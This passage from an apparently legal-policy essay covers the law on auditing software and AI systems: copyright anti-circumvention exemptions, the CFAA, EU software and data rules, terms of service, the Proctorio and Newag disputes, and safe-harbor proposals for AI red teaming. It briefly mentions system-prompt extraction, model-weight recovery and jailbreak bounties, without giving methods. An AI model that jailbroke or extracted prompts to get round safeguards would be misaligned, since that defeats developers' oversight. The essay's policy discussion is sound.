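The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The security researchers Blaze and Bellovin petitioned to renew the security research exemption, and on 28 October 2026 the Copyright Office announced that it intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. It also received 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions, which it grouped into ten classes. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) lists classes on captioning, disc playback, video games, repair, and removing smart-television software that recognises what people watch. None of these concerns AI research. The U.S. Copyright Office's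 *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives deadlines of 7 December 2026 for supporters' evidence and 22 February 2027 for opponents'.

In its notice of 28 October, the Office confirmed that an existing exemption for academic text and data mining covers breaking digital locks to compile AI training data, Gayed reports. Within that exemption's limits, an academic at a non-profit institution may therefore break a lock to help build a model, but has no exemption for breaking one to test whether someone else's model is biased.

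### Opening encrypted traffic

US federal wiretap law generally lets a party to a communication record it, though some states require everyone's consent. An investigator who records exchanges between their own phone and a company's server has a strong defence under the federal rule. Recording exchanges from a volunteer's phone requires at least the volunteer's agreement.

In the EU, the right to observe a program while running it covers much of this work, but altering the program is riskier because the Software Directive reserves alteration for the copyright owner. An investigator who removes certificate pinning from an app's package makes an altered copy. Making changes only in the phone's memory may be safer. Sony v Datel (2024) concerned a product that let players cheat by changing data that a game had stored in memory. The Court of Justice held that this did not infringe copyright in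 the program, because the product did not change the game's code. Frida can change instructions as well as data, so the ruling covers only some of its uses.

The recorded messages may also contain other people's names or locations. An investigator in the EU who keeps them has duties under the GDPR, though the exceptions for journalism and research vary by country.

### Test accounts and terms of service

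The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 American anti-hacking law, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Prosecutors can bring charges and companies can sue under it. For years, some argued that breaking a website's terms counted as exceeding authorised access, which would have made many audits that use fictitious people a crime.

The Supreme Court rejected a broad reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in Van Buren v. United States (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His job gave him access to the database, but department policy forbade using it for private purposes. The court held by six votes to three that he did not violate the Act, because people exceed their authorised access only when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them.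 It compared access to a gate that is either up or down. In a footnote, it left open whether only a technical barrier can close the gate or whether a contract can too.

A year earlier, in Sandvig v. Barr (2020), a federal judge had ruled on a plan much like a sock-puppet audit. Researchers wanted to create fictitious jobseekers and employers to test hiring websites for discrimination. The judge concluded that breaking the websites' terms in this way would not be a crime under the CFAA.

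Borrowing a real user's account is legally riskier. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), an appeals court held that a company broke the CFAA by continuing to access users' Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the users had given permission. If that decision still holds after Van Buren, a courier's permission to use their login might not protect an American investigator once the platform has objected.

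The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the CFAA, as CyberScoop reports. Companies can still sue, and the policy, like the copyright exemption, covers only security research, which excludes many studies of bias or working conditions.

Companies can also use their contracts to restrict reverse engineering. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use forbid users to "reverse engineer, decompile or discover the source code or underlying components" of its services, including its models, except where the law does not allow such a ban. A broad reading of the clause could cover extracting a system prompt or measuring a model's hidden width. Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission when they recovered the final layers of its models, but a union or newspaper investigating the company might not get it.

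Breaking terms of service is rarely a crime, but it can be expensive. In 2022 an appeals court held that the analytics company hiQ probably did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by collecting public LinkedIn profiles. A lower court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000.

The Software Directive voids contract terms that forbid EU users from observing, studying or testing a program. The exception at the end of OpenAI's clause allows for such rules. But the right applies to a copy of a program that the person is allowed to use. Someone with a chatbot's app has a copy of the app but not of the model, so the directive protects tests of the app far better than it protects queries to the server.

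A 2013 EU directive on attacks against computers requires countries to punish people who bypass a security measure to access a system without permission. Its preamble states that breaking terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability. Companies can still close accounts or threaten to sue. AlgorithmWatch ended a study of Instagram's recommendations in July 2021, after Facebook objected that the volunteers' browser extension broke its terms.

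Using a password found in decompiled code is more clearly illegal. In January 2024, a court in Jülich, Germany, fined an IT contractor €3,000 for accessing a database of the software company Modern Solution with a password stored in the company's program. The contractor had discovered that the database exposed customers' data and helped make this public. A careful investigator may find such a password but does not use it. Human Rights Watch and Cure53 were similarly careful when they examined the IJOP app and never contacted its servers.

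### Querying at scale

An auditor who sends thousands of automated queries may have to get past a company's limits on bots. In December 2025, Google sued SerpAPI, a company that collects search results automatically, alleging that it violated section 1201 by getting past such limits. A judge dismissed the case in July 2026 but allowed Google to file it again, according to Techdirt's *dmca 1201*. Reddit has a similar case against SerpAPI, Perplexity (an AI search company) and others over Reddit posts that SerpAPI took from Google's results.

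In *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge*, Stoltz (2026) argues that Reddit's suit threatens researchers and journalists who need automated tools to study the web. This worry is reasonable, because if courts treat a barrier against bots as a control on access to copyrighted work, an auditor could violate section 1201 by using a bot to collect pages that anyone can read without one. The Copyright Office's view that a new account is not a violation would help little, because courts would be ruling on a different technique.

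European research organisations have somewhat better protection. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets them copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access, even when a contract forbids it. Journalists and unions generally have to rely on a weaker rule that lets publishers opt out.

### Publishing code and findings

Publishing a description of what an app does is much safer than publishing the app's code. Copyright protects the code, but not the facts an investigator learns from it. Short excerpts may count as fair use in the United States or as quotation in the EU.

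Section 1201 also bans distributing tools designed mainly to break digital locks, and the temporary exemptions do not lift this ban. A security researcher may be free to unlock an app but not to share the program that did it. The EU's rule on software tools is narrower. It covers only tools whose sole intended purpose is to remove or bypass protection without permission, whereas a general tool such as Frida has many other uses.

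Trade secret law generally allows reverse engineering. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016) treats "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a publicly available or lawfully held product as a lawful way to acquire a secret, although a contract can sometimes forbid it. The directive also protects people who disclose a secret to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. American federal law likewise does not count reverse engineering as an improper means of obtaining a secret. These rules do not override copyright, so a European investigator who decompiles a company's code could infringe its copyright even if trade secret law allows them to learn the secret that way.

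### Proctorio and its critics

Courts rarely reach a final judgment on these questions because defending a case costs so much. Proctorio, which sells software for monitoring students in online exams, settled disputes with two critics.

Erik Johnson, an American student, examined the code of Proctorio's browser extension in 2020 and posted excerpts online to support criticisms of it. Proctorio sent copyright complaints to Twitter, which removed three of Johnson's tweets and later restored them. With EFF's help, Johnson sued Proctorio and asked a federal court to declare the excerpts fair use. He withdrew the suit about a year later, and the two sides issued a joint statement, which appears in Proctorio's *LEGAL UPDATE*. The court never decided whether a student may publish code from exam software to show how it works.

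Ian Linkletter, who worked at a Canadian university, published links to Proctorio's training videos on YouTube. The videos were unlisted, so they did not appear in searches, but anyone with a link could watch them. Proctorio sued in 2020 and obtained a temporary injunction. Linkletter tried to use a provincial law designed to protect public debate from lawsuits, but the case lasted five years before the two sides settled. Slashdot's *Proctorio Settles Curious Lawsuit With Librarian Who Shared Public YouTube Videos* reports Linkletter's statement that the defence had consumed his life savings many times over. The case involved no decompiling, so an investigator can face years in court even without examining a company's code.

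### Newag and the locked trains

The Polish dispute tests European software law more directly. Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), an independent workshop, serviced Impuls trains made by Newag, and some of them then would not start. SPS hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security specialists, who analysed the trains' software and reported in 2023 that it contained hidden locks. Some were set to disable a train that had spent time at a competitor's workshop. Newag denied installing the locks.

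Krechetov and Savenkova (2024) report in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* that in Warsaw, Newag sued SPS and the researchers, alleging defamation and copyright infringement. The copyright case opened on 28 August 2024, with Newag demanding almost 6 million złotys (about €1.4 million). Woźniak reports in *Newag admits* that the company has acknowledged that the researchers did not modify the trains' software.

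That admission weakens any suggestion that the researchers created the locks or made the trains unsafe. It does not settle the copyright claim, because decompiling a program can infringe copyright even if the program is left unchanged. The Top System judgment could help the defence, because the Belgian agency also wanted to disable a function that stopped its software from working properly. But Newag could dispute whether a workshop's contractors have the same rights as the railway that bought the trains. A court would also have to decide whether a deliberate lock counts as an error.

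### Proposed protection for good-faith AI research

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies make a legal commitment not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find, and a technical commitment to protect researchers' accounts. To protect accounts, a company could let an independent body, such as a university, approve researchers in advance, or it could give suspended researchers a proper explanation and a way to appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

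The technical commitment addresses the problem Perlmutter identified, the platform's control over access. A promise not to sue does little to help a researcher who loses their account halfway through a study.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) extends the proposal by recommending a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports about more than security, and a centre that passes reports to every affected developer. The centre would be useful because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

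Companies have adopted parts of this. Many already promised not to sue over conventional security research, and Longpre and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI had extended its promise to some academic work on model safety. That year Anthropic began offering up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that worked across many dangerous topics. HackerOne has since written a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor for companies to adopt. According to CyberScoop, it is meant to cover research on AI safety and unintended behaviour as well as security flaws.

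All these promises are voluntary, and the companies with the most to hide have the least reason to make them. They also protect some kinds of investigation better than others. For example, a programme that pays for jailbreaks does not protect a union investigating how a delivery app ranks its couriers.

The case for keeping some restrictions is strongest where an investigation gives investigators access to other people's data. Whatever their motives, the contractor in the Modern Solution case could see the records of hundreds of thousands of customers who had not consented. Rules can address this problem without banning research, for example by requiring investigators to use their own accounts and to stop as soon as they find other people's data.

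Trade secrets deserve some protection too. A competitor could copy a scoring formula that took years to develop, and people might game a fraud detector once they knew its rules. These risks are a better reason to limit what investigators publish than to stop them from investigating. Binns and colleagues, for instance, could report Uber's share of fares without releasing anything a competitor could use to set prices.

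Publishing a flaw can also help attackers, as the opponents of the AI exemption warned. Security researchers therefore usually tell the company first and give it time to fix the flaw, as Carlini and colleagues did before publishing their attack. Prior notice works less well when the problem is a practice the company chose. If investigators tell a company they have found unlawful tracking, it can switch the tracking off, deny that it was significant, and leave them with recordings of an old version. They therefore have good reason to preserve the evidence, and perhaps take it to a regulator, before contacting the company.
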